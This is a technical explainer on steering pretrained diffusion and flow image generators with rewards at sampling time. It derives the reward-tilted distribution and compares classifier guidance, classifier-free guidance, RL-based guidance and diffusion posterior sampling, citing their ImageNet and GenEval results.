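# Steering a pretrained generative model with a reward at sampling time, compared with classifier guidance

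## A pretrained model, a reward and the distribution that combines them

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as images, protein structures or sentences. Reward-based steering techniques make such a model produce outputs with a desired property without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The user supplies a reward, a function r(x) that scores a finished output x, and the steering method uses the score to shift, select or re-weight the random steps by which the model builds an output. A reward might measure how well an image matches a caption, or how tightly a designed protein is predicted to bind to its target. Classifier guidance, an older technique, has the same goal but uses a separate network trained to recognise the property in unfinished, noisy outputs.

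The usual alternative to steering is to train the model further on the reward. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, a tutorial written with protein design in mind, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prefer steering when further training would take too many resources. They note that steering can also improve a model that has already had this training. However, steering requires more computation for every output. How much work it takes to change the reward later depends on how separate the model and the reward stay during sampling.

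### How a diffusion model generates

Researchers developed most steering methods of this kind for diffusion models. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the basic idea from statistical physics. Noise is added to the data in many small steps, slowly destroying its structure, and a model is trained to reverse each step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this idea could produce high-quality images, and its version is still the easiest to describe.

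Training starts from a clean example x₀. The training program picks a step t at random between 1 and T and mixes the example with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the settings of Ho and colleagues, who used T = 1000, less than one per cent of the original signal's amplitude remains at the end. The network predicts the noise ε from x_t and t, and training reduces the squared error of this prediction.

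Sampling runs the other way. It begins with pure noise and repeats one kind of step:

next state = μ(x_t, t) + σ_t · z

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its size. To compute the mean μ, the sampler subtracts a small fraction of the network's predicted noise from x_t and rescales the result slightly. It then adds random noise because many slightly cleaner states could have led to x_t, so the exact reverse of a noising step is a distribution over those states. This distribution is close to a Gaussian when the steps are small. Ho and colleagues leave the noise out only in the last step. Their sampler runs the network 1000 times per image, or 1000 function evaluations (NFE), the usual measure of sampling compute.

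Two further quantities come with every trained diffusion model. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy data, ∇ log p_t(x_t), and points in the direction in which noisy data become denser fastest. (It has nothing to do with the score that a reward assigns.) The denoised estimate, E[x₀ | x_t], is the model's average guess at the finished output given the current noisy state. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives the link between them, known as Tweedie's identity. If noising simply adds Gaussian noise of variance s to x₀, then

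E[x₀ | x_t] = x_t + s · ∇ log p_t(x_t)

The noisy density is a sum of Gaussian bells, one centred on each clean output, and the gradient of each bell's log density points towards its centre. Averaging these gradients, weighted by how likely each clean output is to have produced x_t, gives the gradient of the log noisy density. This equals the average clean output minus x_t, divided by s. The predicted noise is the same gradient up to sign and scale, so a single run of the network gives the gradient, the average clean output and the noise.

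The denoised estimate is an average of possible outputs, so it may not be a possible output itself. For example, if a model produces only −1 and +1, with equal probability, the denoised estimate for a noisy state at 0 is 0.

Flow models learn a velocity instead of the noise. Along the straight mixture (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, the network predicts the average direction from data to noise. The standard sampler follows that velocity backwards from noise to a finished output, and its only random draw is the starting noise. Diffusion models also have a deterministic sampler, and Lu shows that with an exact score it passes through the same distributions of noisy states as the random one. But the individual paths differ, and a method that works by altering random steps needs a random sampler.

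### Reward against distance from the prior

A user who cared about nothing except the reward could search for the output with the highest score. With a learned reward that is risky, since the search may end at an output that exploits a flaw in the scoring, or return the same few outputs over and over. The standard objective therefore sets a price on leaving the prior, p(x), which is the distribution of outputs that the pretrained model produces before any steering. For any distribution q over finished outputs, let

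J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward under q. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q(x)/p(x)). The divergence is zero when q equals the prior p and infinite when q gives positive probability to outputs that the prior never produces. Each unit of divergence lowers the objective by β, a positive number.

This objective has an explicit maximiser, the reward-tilted distribution:

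π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(r(x)/β)]

The constant Z, which must be finite, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that π is optimal, write out the divergence of q from π:

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ p) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π). Only the last term depends on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest exactly when q = π. This proof is Lu's, but Lu writes the tilt as exp(βr), so a larger β in that notation means a stronger tilt. Uehara and colleagues write α for the weight on the KL term, which is β here.

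A smaller β tilts the distribution more strongly towards high reward, and a very large β leaves the prior almost unchanged. If the prior produces one output a thousand times less often than another, the rarer one needs a reward higher by β · ln 1000, about 6.9β, to be equally likely under the tilted distribution. An output that the prior never produces has zero probability under the tilted distribution, whatever its reward.

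Bayes' rule is a special case. Suppose the wanted property is a label y, and a classifier supplies p(y | x), the probability that the finished output x has it. Set r(x)/β = log p(y | x). The factor exp(r(x)/β) is then p(y | x) itself, Z is the share p(y) of the prior's outputs that have the label, and

π(x) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y) = p(x | y)

Conditioning on a label is therefore reward tilting with a particular reward. By analogy, exp(r(x)/β) is called the alignment likelihood for any reward, though it can exceed 1, so it is not in general a probability. If the reward has a maximum, dividing the factor by its largest value leaves π unchanged and gives a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability of keeping an output. If we draw outputs from the prior and keep each with that probability, the kept outputs follow π exactly. Other methods are needed only because this one can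 take too much compute. If it keeps one output in a million, each usable sample takes, on average, a million complete runs of the model.

For finished outputs, the prior, given by the pretrained model, and the likelihood, given by the reward, are separate factors in π. A user can therefore replace either one without changing the other, and the formula for π still holds. Uehara and colleagues sort rewards into classifiers, known models of a measurement (used, for example, to fill in the missing part of a picture) and predictors of a quantity such as binding affinity. Some rewards are physics simulations with no usable gradient, but all of them can be computed from a finished x alone.

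### Where the separation stops

The reward applies only to finished outputs, but a diffusion sampler spends nearly all its time on unfinished states. Steering during sampling therefore requires a version of the tilt for every noise level. In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues multiplied the model's distribution by a second, positive function at each noise level, treated the change as a small perturbation of each sampling step, and used the result to restore noisy and incomplete images. The remaining problem is to find the function that makes the finished outputs follow π exactly.

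Lu's derivation answers this by adding noise to the tilted distribution. Write k(x_t | x₀) for the probability density with which noising turns x₀ into x_t. The noisy version of π has the density

π_t(x_t) = ∫ k(x_t | x₀) · p(x₀) · exp(r(x₀)/β) dx₀ / Z = p_t(x_t) · h_t(x_t) / Z

with

h_t(x_t) = E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t]

The second equality is Bayes' rule again: k(x_t | x₀) · p(x₀) equals p_t(x_t) times the probability density of x₀ given x_t. The function h_t is the noisy likelihood, the expected value of exp(r/β) over the finished outputs that a half-finished sample could still become. Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum:

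∇ log π_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log h_t(x_t)

Exact guidance thus adds one term to the model's own score. For a label y, the noisy likelihood is p(y | x_t), the probability that a sample now at x_t will end up with that label. The formula then becomes the one that *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives for controlled generation.

The same function h also determines the individual random steps. In the exact steered sampler, the probability of moving from one state to the next is the model's own probability times the ratio of h at the new state to h at the old one. Over a complete run, the intermediate values of h cancel, leaving exp(r(x₀)/β) divided by h at the starting noise. This divisor is practically constant because pure noise carries almost no information about the final output, so the finished samples follow π. Uehara and colleagues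 show that, for small steps, this reweighting shifts the mean of the model's Gaussian step by σ_t² · ∇ log h_t(x_t) and leaves the random term unchanged. A sampler can therefore use h either to shift the steps or to select among them.

The soft value function, β · log h_t(x_t), expresses h_t in units of reward. It differs from the average reward of the possible completions. If a half-finished sample will earn a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, the average is 2, but the soft value is about 2.2 when β = 10 and about 3.3 when β = 1. The soft value is higher at the smaller β because the tilt is stronger, which gives more weight to the chance of a high reward.

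The prior and the reward are no longer separate here, because the expectation in h_t is taken over the prior's completions of x_t. The noisy likelihood therefore depends on the prior as well as the reward. A one-dimensional example is enough to show how strongly it depends on the prior.

Let β = 1 and r(x) = 2x, so that larger numbers are better, and let the prior be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. Multiplying its density by exp(2x) and completing the square gives a Gaussian with mean 2v and variance v. The narrow prior N(0, 1) tilts to N(2, 1), and the wide prior N(0, 4) tilts to N(8, 4). Now add noise of variance 1. Given the noisy state x_t, the finished output is Gaussian with mean v·x_t/(v + 1) and variance v/(v + 1), from which

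log h_t(x_t) = (2v/(v + 1)) · (x_t + 1)

The exact guiding gradient is therefore 2v/(v + 1), which is 1 for the narrow prior and 1.6 for the wide prior. The first value also follows from the noised distributions. Noising turns N(0, 1) into N(0, 2), with score −x_t/2, and turns its tilted version N(2, 1) into N(2, 2), with score −(x_t − 2)/2. The second score exceeds the first by 1 at every x_t.

The reward was 2x both times. What changed is how much of x_t comes from the output and how much from the noise. Under the narrow prior a large x_t is probably in good part noise, so moving it up by one unit raises the expected finished output by only half a unit. Under the wide prior the same move raises it by 0.8. For a general noise variance s the gradient is 2v/(v + s):

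| Noise variance | Guiding gradient, prior N(0, 1) | Guiding gradient, prior N(0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Near the end of sampling, both gradients approach 2, the slope of the reward, so the prior hardly matters. At high noise, when the sampler determines the coarse features of an output, the correct gradient for one prior is almost four times that for the other.

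The mismatch matters when a guiding gradient computed for one model is used with another. If the narrow prior's gradient steers the wide prior at every noise level, starting from very high noise, Lu's reverse-time equation gives samples with mean (8/3) · ln 4, about 3.7, instead of the target mean of 8. Steering the narrow prior with the wide prior's gradient also gives a mean of 3.7, because the expression is symmetric in the two variances, but the target mean is then 2, so the samples overshoot. Both errors would be hard to spot from the samples alone, which form a Gaussian with the right spread but the wrong mean.

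For a given reward, the noisy likelihood depends on the pretrained model only through the distribution it generates. Two models that reproduce the same data equally well, under the same noising, have the same noisy likelihood, so a guide built for one should work for the other. The guide becomes unreliable when the second model was trained on different data or had further training that changed its output distribution.

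### Training for the noisy likelihood, or approximating it

Except in toy cases like this one, nobody can compute h_t exactly, because it is an average over everything the model might still produce. One option is to train a network to approximate it. Classifier guidance, as in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), does this for labels by training a classifier on noisy inputs. For a general reward, Uehara and colleagues describe running the pretrained model many times, storing the half-finished states with the rewards of the outputs they led to, and fitting a network by regression to predict exp(r/β) from the state. The function with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional expectation, which is h_t. Once the network is trained, each evaluation takes little compute. But the network is specific to one reward and one prior, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion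 Alignment* (2026) attributes the lack of such networks to the burden of repeating large-scale training for each new model or improved reward.

The other way is to approximate h_t while sampling, using the reward unchanged. The approximation that needs the least computation applies the reward to the denoised estimate. This gives the exact gradient in the Gaussian example, but a Gaussian prior with a linear reward is an especially easy case. For the model that produces only −1 and +1, a reward of x² is 1 for every possible output, yet at a noisy state of 0 the denoised estimate is 0, so the approximation gives a reward of 0. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* reports that the bias can be substantial at high noise. One can instead finish several samples from the current state and average exp(r/β) over them. This avoids relying on a single denoised estimate, but it multiplies the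 function evaluations, and the average is noisy when there are few samples. Approximating h_t during sampling keeps the reward interchangeable but requires extra computation or makes sampling less accurate, and hardness results limit what any method of this kind can achieve in general.

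## Classifier guidance on ImageNet

In 2021 the most convincing computer-generated photographs came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. GANs also had a control that diffusion models lacked. Users could narrow the range of a trained GAN's random input to make each image more convincing, but the images became less varied. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI gave diffusion models a similar control by steering them with a classifier. Reducing the random noise in each sampling step or scaling up the model's score did not work, because both made the images blurry and smooth. They tested classifier guidance on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that each carry one of 1000 labels, such as "goldfish" or "cheeseburger".

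### A classifier for noisy images

To steer towards a label y, a sampler needs the noisy likelihood p(y | x_t), and Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier to estimate it. They added noise to labelled photographs at randomly chosen levels, exactly as in the training of the diffusion model, and trained the classifier to predict the label from the noisy image and the noise level. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct label, and its average is smallest when the classifier outputs the true p(y | x_t). Ordinary classification training therefore estimates the noisy likelihood without running the diffusion model. The estimate suits the diffusion model as long as the images it generates are distributed like the photographs.

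The classifier was much smaller than the diffusion model. Its architecture was the half of the diffusion network that compresses an image, followed by a layer that outputs class probabilities. For 256×256 images, it had 54 million parameters, against the diffusion model's 554 million. Training it took the equivalent of 46 days on one Nvidia V100 processor, against 916 for the diffusion model. The classifier was trained on noisy images because it had to judge them during sampling, just as a discriminator that steers a language model has to judge unfinished sentences. A standard classifier, trained only on clean photographs, can't directly replace it, but can judge the denoised estimate instead.

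### From a label to a shifted step

Each sampling step moves from a state x_{t+1} to a slightly cleaner state x_t. Conditioning on the label changes the distribution of the step to

p(x_t | x_{t+1}, y) = p(x_t | x_{t+1}) · p(y | x_t) / p(y | x_{t+1})

This is Bayes' rule, simplified because the noise that turns x_t into x_{t+1} does not depend on the label y. Once x_t is known, x_{t+1} gives no further information about y. The denominator is constant because the sampler has already reached x_{t+1} when it draws x_t.

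The model's own step is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Multiplying it by the output of a neural network gives a distribution with no simple form, so Dhariwal and Nichol replaced the classifier's log-probability with its first-order Taylor expansion around μ:

log p(y | x_t) ≈ log p(y | μ) + (x_t − μ)ᵀg

where g is the gradient of log p(y | x_t) at x_t = μ. Adding this to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives, up to a constant,

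−½ (x_t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_t − μ) + (x_t − μ)ᵀg = −½ (x_t − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_t − μ − Σg) + ½ gᵀΣg

The last term does not contain x_t, so it can be treated as a constant. The other terms give the logarithm of a Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and a mean of μ + Σg. The approximation is good if the classifier's log-probability is nearly linear over the width of one step, as it is when the steps are many and small. Uehara and colleagues give the same shift for a general reward, but here a trained classifier replaces the exact noisy likelihood.

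The sampler starts from pure noise and repeats the following. It runs the diffusion model once to get μ and Σ. It runs the classifier on the current noisy image and computes the gradient of log p(y | x_t) with respect to the pixels. Then it draws the next state from a Gaussian with mean μ + s·Σg and covariance Σ. The number s is the guidance scale, and s = 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule. (The derivation takes the gradient at μ and the published algorithm takes it at the current state, which makes little difference when the steps are small.)

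A deterministic sampler draws no random step, so this derivation does not apply to it. Dhariwal and Nichol instead added the classifier's gradient to the model's score. Because the predicted noise is the score up to sign and scale, this amounts to replacing the prediction ε(x_t) with

ε̂(x_t) = ε(x_t) − s · √(1 − a_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

and running the deterministic sampler as usual. The algorithm as printed leaves out s, but the experiments used it.

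### What the guidance scale did

Dhariwal and Nichol compared generated images with real ones mainly by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). A network trained for image recognition, Inception-V3, turns every image into a list of numbers that describe its content. One then computes the mean m and covariance C of these features for the real images and for the generated ones. The distance is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^{1/2})

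A lower Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is better, and both unconvincing images and missing variety raise it. Precision and recall measure these faults separately. Precision measures fidelity as the fraction of generated images whose features fall in the region occupied by real images. Recall measures diversity as the fraction of real images whose features fall in the region occupied by generated ones. The Inception score is high when the Inception network confidently assigns each image to one class and all classes appear. It doesn't measure variety within a class, so a model that had memorised a few photographs of each class could score well.

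The main comparison, at 256×256 pixels, used two diffusion models. The unconditional model was trained without labels. The class-conditional model received the label as an extra input in training and could generate a requested class without guidance.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 39.70 |
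| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 32.92 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 95.41 |
| Class-conditional | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 100.98 |
| Class-conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 186.70 |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 283.92 |

The unconditional model got worse at scale 1, where the theory is exact. With a perfect model and classifier, requesting each class as often as it occurs in the data would reproduce the prior, so the FID would stay about the same. Dhariwal and Nichol noticed that at scale 1 the classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50% for the finished samples, but the samples did not look like that class. The gradient was too weak to bring the probability close to 100%, but larger scales did. In their example, samples for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" are unconvincing at scale 1 and mostly look like corgis at scale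 10.

The best result came from guiding the model that already knew the label. This is no longer conditioning in the sense of Bayes' rule. The class-conditional model samples from p(x | y), and multiplying by p(y | x) once more gives

p(x | y) · p(y | x) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)²

so the label counts twice. The FID fell from 10.94 to 4.59 and precision rose, but recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52. At scale 10 this trade went too far for the FID, which nearly doubled as recall dropped to 0.32.

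With these results diffusion models overtook GANs on ImageNet. BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN in the comparison, had an FID of 6.95, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of only 0.28. The guided model reached an FID of 4.59 with 250 steps per image, and 5.44 with 25 steps of the deterministic sampler. No single guidance scale worked everywhere, so users have to find it by trial for each model and sampler. With 250 steps the best scales were 0.5 at 128×128 pixels, 1 at 256×256 and 4 at 512×512, and with 25 deterministic steps they were 1.25, 2.5 and 9.

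### Why a scaled gradient misses the target

Dhariwal and Nichol justified scales above 1 by noting that s · ∇ log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)^s. They interpreted guidance at scale s as replacing the classifier's distribution with a sharper one. The identity is correct for each input taken alone, but it does not imply that the finished images follow the tilted distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)^s, because the sampler applies the gradient to unfinished images.

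For that target, the exact noisy likelihood is the average of p(y | x₀)^s over the finished images x₀ that x_t could still become. The scaled gradient instead uses the average of p(y | x₀), raised to the power s. Suppose x_t could become either of two images with equal probability, and the classifier gives them class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With s = 2, the exact value is the average of the squares, (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, but the scaled gradient uses the square of the average, 0.5² = 0.25.

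A constant error would do no harm, since gradients ignore constants, but this error changes during sampling. Let q be the probability that x_t will become the better image. The two guiding gradients are then

- scaled: ∇ log (0.1 + 0.8q)² = 1.6/(0.1 + 0.8q) · ∇q
- exact: ∇ log (0.01 + 0.8q) = 0.8/(0.01 + 0.8q) · ∇q

At q = 0.5 the scaled factor is 3.2 and the exact one is 1.95, so the scaled gradient pushes about 64% too hard towards the better image. Below q = 0.1 it pushes too weakly. If a random sampler with very small steps starts from q = 0.5 and follows the gradient of log g(q), the share of runs that end at the better image is the integral of g(q)⁻² from 0 to 0.5 divided by the integral from 0 to 1. The exact function gives 98.8%, which matches the target of 0.81/0.82, and the scaled one gives 99.3%. The worse image appears in 0.7% of runs instead of 1.2%, a little over half as often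 as it should.

The error is larger when finished images leave no doubt about their label, so that p(y | x₀) is always 0 or 1. Raising these values to the power s doesn't change them, so the target is p(x | y) at every scale. The exact gradient is therefore the one for s = 1, and a scale of 10 makes it ten times too strong. Many ImageNet photographs come close to this case because they clearly show one class. Some of the scaling in the experiments probably made up for a classifier whose gradient was too weak. The rest of the gain in precision, and the matching loss of recall, came from moving away from the intended distribution.

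### Objections to the classifier, and two repairs

Soon after classifier guidance appeared, Ho and Salimans (2022) criticised it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They objected that it requires an extra classifier trained on noisy data, so the many classifiers that already exist cannot be used. They also argued that guidance might improve the FID and the Inception score by fooling the image classifier that both scores depend on, rather than by making better images. Changing an image step by step along a classifier's gradient is also how one builds an adversarial attack, a set of small changes that makes a classifier give a wrong answer while a person sees no difference.

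Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, accepted much of this criticism and tried to repair the classifier. They argue that normal training does little to make the gradients correct, because the loss depends on the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the training images, and two classifiers can agree on those while having different gradients. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images helps somewhat, but they also trained the classifier to withstand adversarial attacks. For each noisy training image, they make up to seven small changes along the gradient, staying within a fixed distance of the original, and stop as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong. The classifier then learns the correct label for the altered image. Earlier research had found that the gradients of such robust classifiers highlight features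 that people associate with the class, such as the outline of an animal, whereas ordinary gradients look like noise.

They used this classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional model at 128×128 pixels. The FID improved from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82, but recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56, so some of the gain in precision may come from the usual trade of diversity for fidelity. A survey of human raters gives better evidence, because changes that fool only a network should not impress people. The raters saw 200 pairs of images, and the two images in each pair were made with different classifiers but the same label and random numbers. The robust classifier had a real but modest advantage, with 40.4% of 5018 answers favouring it, 32.4% favouring the ordinary one, and the rest expressing no preference. The best guidance scale was 1 with the robust classifier, up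 from 0.5 with the ordinary one.

A classifier can also be overconfident. It is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% have the label. For a choice between two classes, the gradient of log p equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the network's raw output. A classifier that reaches p = 0.99 too early therefore supplies only 1% of that gradient, and the remaining steps run almost without guidance. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, fine-tuned a classifier trained on noisy images, adding a penalty on the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. FID fell from 6.15 to 5.94, precision rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66. (These FIDs are higher than the 2.97 above because they come from 10,000 images instead of 50,000, and FID rises when the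 sample is small.) Their best FID, 2.13 from 50,000 images, came from using classifiers trained on clean images.

### Building the label into the generator

Ho and Salimans themselves removed the classifier. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(y | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | y) − ∇ log p(x_t)

The right-hand side contains only scores of diffusion models. The difference between a conditional and an unconditional model thus acts as an implicit classifier, and nobody has to train one separately. A single network can supply both scores. During training, the program replaces the label with a blank in a small share of the examples, so that the network also learns to generate without one. Ho and Salimans tried shares of 10%, 20% and 50%, and found the two smaller ones about equally good and the largest worse. At each sampling step the network runs twice, with the label and with the blank, and the sampler uses the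 combination

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, y) − w · ε(x_t)

Setting w = 0 gives the ordinary conditional model. Larger values push the sample further from what the model would produce without a label. The total guidance strength relative to the unconditional prior is 1 + w.

At 128×128 pixels and 256 steps, classifier-free guidance showed the same kind of trade as classifier guidance:

| w | FID | Inception score |
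|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The FID was best with a little guidance, while the Inception score kept rising well beyond the point where the FID began to worsen. Strongly guided images also had saturated colours. The best FID was 2.43, better than the 2.97 of classifier guidance, but it required two runs of the generator per step. At 128 steps, where both methods use about the same number of runs, the best FID was 3.02, so removing the classifier did not improve the FID when the amount of computation was similar.

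The experiment is relevant to the adversarial objection. The outputs of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function, so the difference between two of them is generally not the gradient of a classifier, and following it is not a gradient attack on one. The scores still improved, so guidance can raise them without fooling a classifier through such an attack. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance may still have raised its scores that way.

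Classifier-free guidance has since become the standard method, but it partly gives up the separation between the prior and the likelihood. The condition is built into the generator, so users can only request the kinds of condition used in its training. Kawar and colleagues defend the separate classifier for this reason. Users can add new classes by training only the classifier, and can request two classes in the same image by adding their gradients. A generator with built-in labels would need an extra label for every such combination.

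### Where strong guidance sends the samples

Classifier-free guidance has the same scaling error. At every noise level it multiplies powers of the two noisy densities, which gives a different result from forming the intended distribution of finished images first and then adding noise. Arwen Bradley and Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2024 that random and deterministic samplers with the same guidance produce different distributions, and that neither is the intended one.

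Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out where the samples go instead. In their model of the problem, the images for a given prompt form several Gaussian clusters, all at the same distance from a common centre. The unconditional model is a single Gaussian at that centre. This reflects the observation that unconditional models are usually much cruder than conditional ones. With total strength γ = 1 + w and a deterministic sampler, the guided distribution is the product of two factors:

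- a copy of the conditional distribution in which each cluster is γ times as far from the centre and has γ times its original variance
- a weight that is largest at one particular output, the one that the sampler produces when the starting noise is exactly zero

The stretching exaggerates the features that distinguish a cluster. The weight pulls samples back towards a single prototype, so variety disappears.

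One of their examples shows how this differs from the tilted distribution. The conditional distribution is an equal mixture of two Gaussians at −3 and 3 with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian at 0 with variance 1. For γ = 3, the tilted distribution p(x | y)³ · p(x)⁻² has peaks of variance 1 at almost exactly −9 and 9. Half of its samples on the right-hand side lie below 9. The formula of Pfrommer and colleagues puts about three quarters of the guided samples on that side below 9, because the weight shifts them towards the centre.

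Other kinds of output survive the collapse because the weight never becomes narrower than a single original cluster, however strong the guidance. This was tested on image generators including FLUX, a large text-to-image model. The experiments used prompts whose unguided samples split about evenly between two types, such as an animal facing left or right, and generated 512 images at each guidance strength. The prototype was found by removing the coarse structure from the starting noise, since exactly zero noise gave distorted images for some prompts. The share of images of the prototype's type grew as the guidance became stronger, but some of the other type remained even at high strength.

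### A tuned model as an implicit classifier

An implicit classifier can also come from a reward instead of a label. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a diffusion model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward of its outputs. With the usual penalty of β for each unit of divergence from the original model, the optimum is the reward-tilted distribution. The ratio of the tuned model's density to the base model's density is then exp(r(x)/β), up to a constant. If one adds noise to both distributions, their ratio at each noise level is the noisy likelihood h_t, again up to a constant. The difference between their scores is therefore the exact guiding gradient for that reward, and a sampler can use it without evaluating the reward.

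Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, used this difference to vary the strength of the tuning after training:

guided score = base score + w · (tuned score − base score)

A value of w = 0 gives the base model and w = 1 gives the tuned one. Values in between weaken the tuning, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond it. Jin and colleagues argue that guidance with w is equivalent to retraining with a penalty of β/w. In a one-dimensional test with a mild linear reward, the samples closely followed the predicted curves. In general, though, the equivalence has the same flaw as a scaled classifier gradient. When w is not 1, the sampler uses h_t raised to the power w, but it should use the average of exp(w·r/β). Jin and colleagues concede that the guided samples need not follow the intended distribution. They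 also concede that their theory does not cover models tuned with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rates each output against others for the same prompt, because GRPO's optimum is not the reward-tilted distribution.

Their strongest results nevertheless came from GRPO-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. On GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position, the base model scored 64.44%, the tuned model 93.20% and the guided model 94.35% at w = 1.4. For a version tuned to write legible text in images, text accuracy rose from 88.6% at w = 1 to 93.0% at w = 2.8. But aesthetic quality, a held-out reward that the steering did not use, fell from 5.20 to 5.00 over the same range, compared with 5.40 for the base model. Extrapolating too far can also lower the reward that a model was tuned for. A model tuned to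 make images hard to compress did so best at w = 1.6 and less well at w = 3.

Up to this point the difference steers the same base model that it came from. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, apply it to a larger model that has had no such tuning. Their method, AlignGraft, works with flow models and adds velocities instead of scores:

guided velocity = large model's velocity + w · (small tuned velocity − small base velocity)

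The three models must share a noising process and a latent space, the compressed representation in which they generate images. Xie and colleagues prove that, at any single noise level, adding the velocity difference exactly multiplies the large model's noisy density by the small pair's density ratio. They name two approximations that prevent the finished images from following the large model's own reward-tilted distribution. One is the scaling problem of classifier-free guidance, and the other is the use of the small model's noisy likelihood in place of the large model's. As with the narrow and wide Gaussian priors earlier, this substitution is sound only to the extent that the two models produce similar outputs.

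The transfer worked well. The small pair was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) before and after tuning on GenEval. Guidance from this pair raised the untuned Large version (8 billion parameters) from 0.68 to 0.90 on the GenEval test, close to the tuned small model's 0.93. Its score for placing objects in the right position rose from 0.28 to 0.91. With a pair tuned on PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, the large model scored 0.3360 on a different preference score, HPS v2.1, up from 0.3072 without guidance and above the tuned small model's 0.3318. A transfer between two FLUX models of equal size recovered 70% of the original gain in HPS v2.1.

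Too much guidance again made results worse. When Xie and colleagues varied w from 0.5 to as high as 8, five of six scores rose and then fell, with preference and composition peaking between 2 and 4. Only the accuracy of text in images levelled off. Each sampling step needs two extra runs of the small model and no evaluation of the reward. Steering by a new reward, however, requires fine-tuning the small model on it first.

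## Guiding with an off-the-shelf network applied to the denoised estimate

Classifier guidance cannot use the many image classifiers, face recognisers and object detectors trained on clean data. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Hyungjin Chung and colleagues introduced in 2022, can use them because it applies the reward to the denoised estimate instead of the noisy state. It requires no training and works with any reward that has a gradient. Chung and colleagues designed it for inverse problems, such as recovering a photograph from a blurred copy. In that case, the reward measures how closely an output would match the blurred copy if it were blurred in the same way.

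### One guided step

At each step the sampler runs the diffusion model on the current state x_t and computes the denoised estimate from the predicted noise:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε(x_t, t)) / √a_t

The sampler applies the reward to the denoised estimate x̂₀ and computes the gradient of r(x̂₀)/β with respect to x_t. It then takes its ordinary step and adds this gradient, multiplied by a guidance scale.

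By the chain rule, the gradient is Jᵀ∇r(x̂₀)/β, where J is the matrix of derivatives of x̂₀ with respect to x_t. Computing it requires a backward pass through the reward network and then the diffusion model, keeping each layer's intermediate results in memory until the pass is through that layer. In classifier guidance on ImageNet, the gradient passed only through a classifier a tenth the size of the diffusion model. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) names the extra time and memory as a drawback of DPS, and several later methods avoid the backward pass through the diffusion model.

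That pass also has the benefit of weakening the reward's gradient in directions where the possible completions hardly differ. It multiplies the gradient by J, and if noising simply adds Gaussian noise of variance s, J equals the covariance of the finished output given x_t, divided by s. For example, if every plausible completion of a half-finished portrait has a dark background, a reward for bright pixels will do little to lighten the background.

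### Universal guidance

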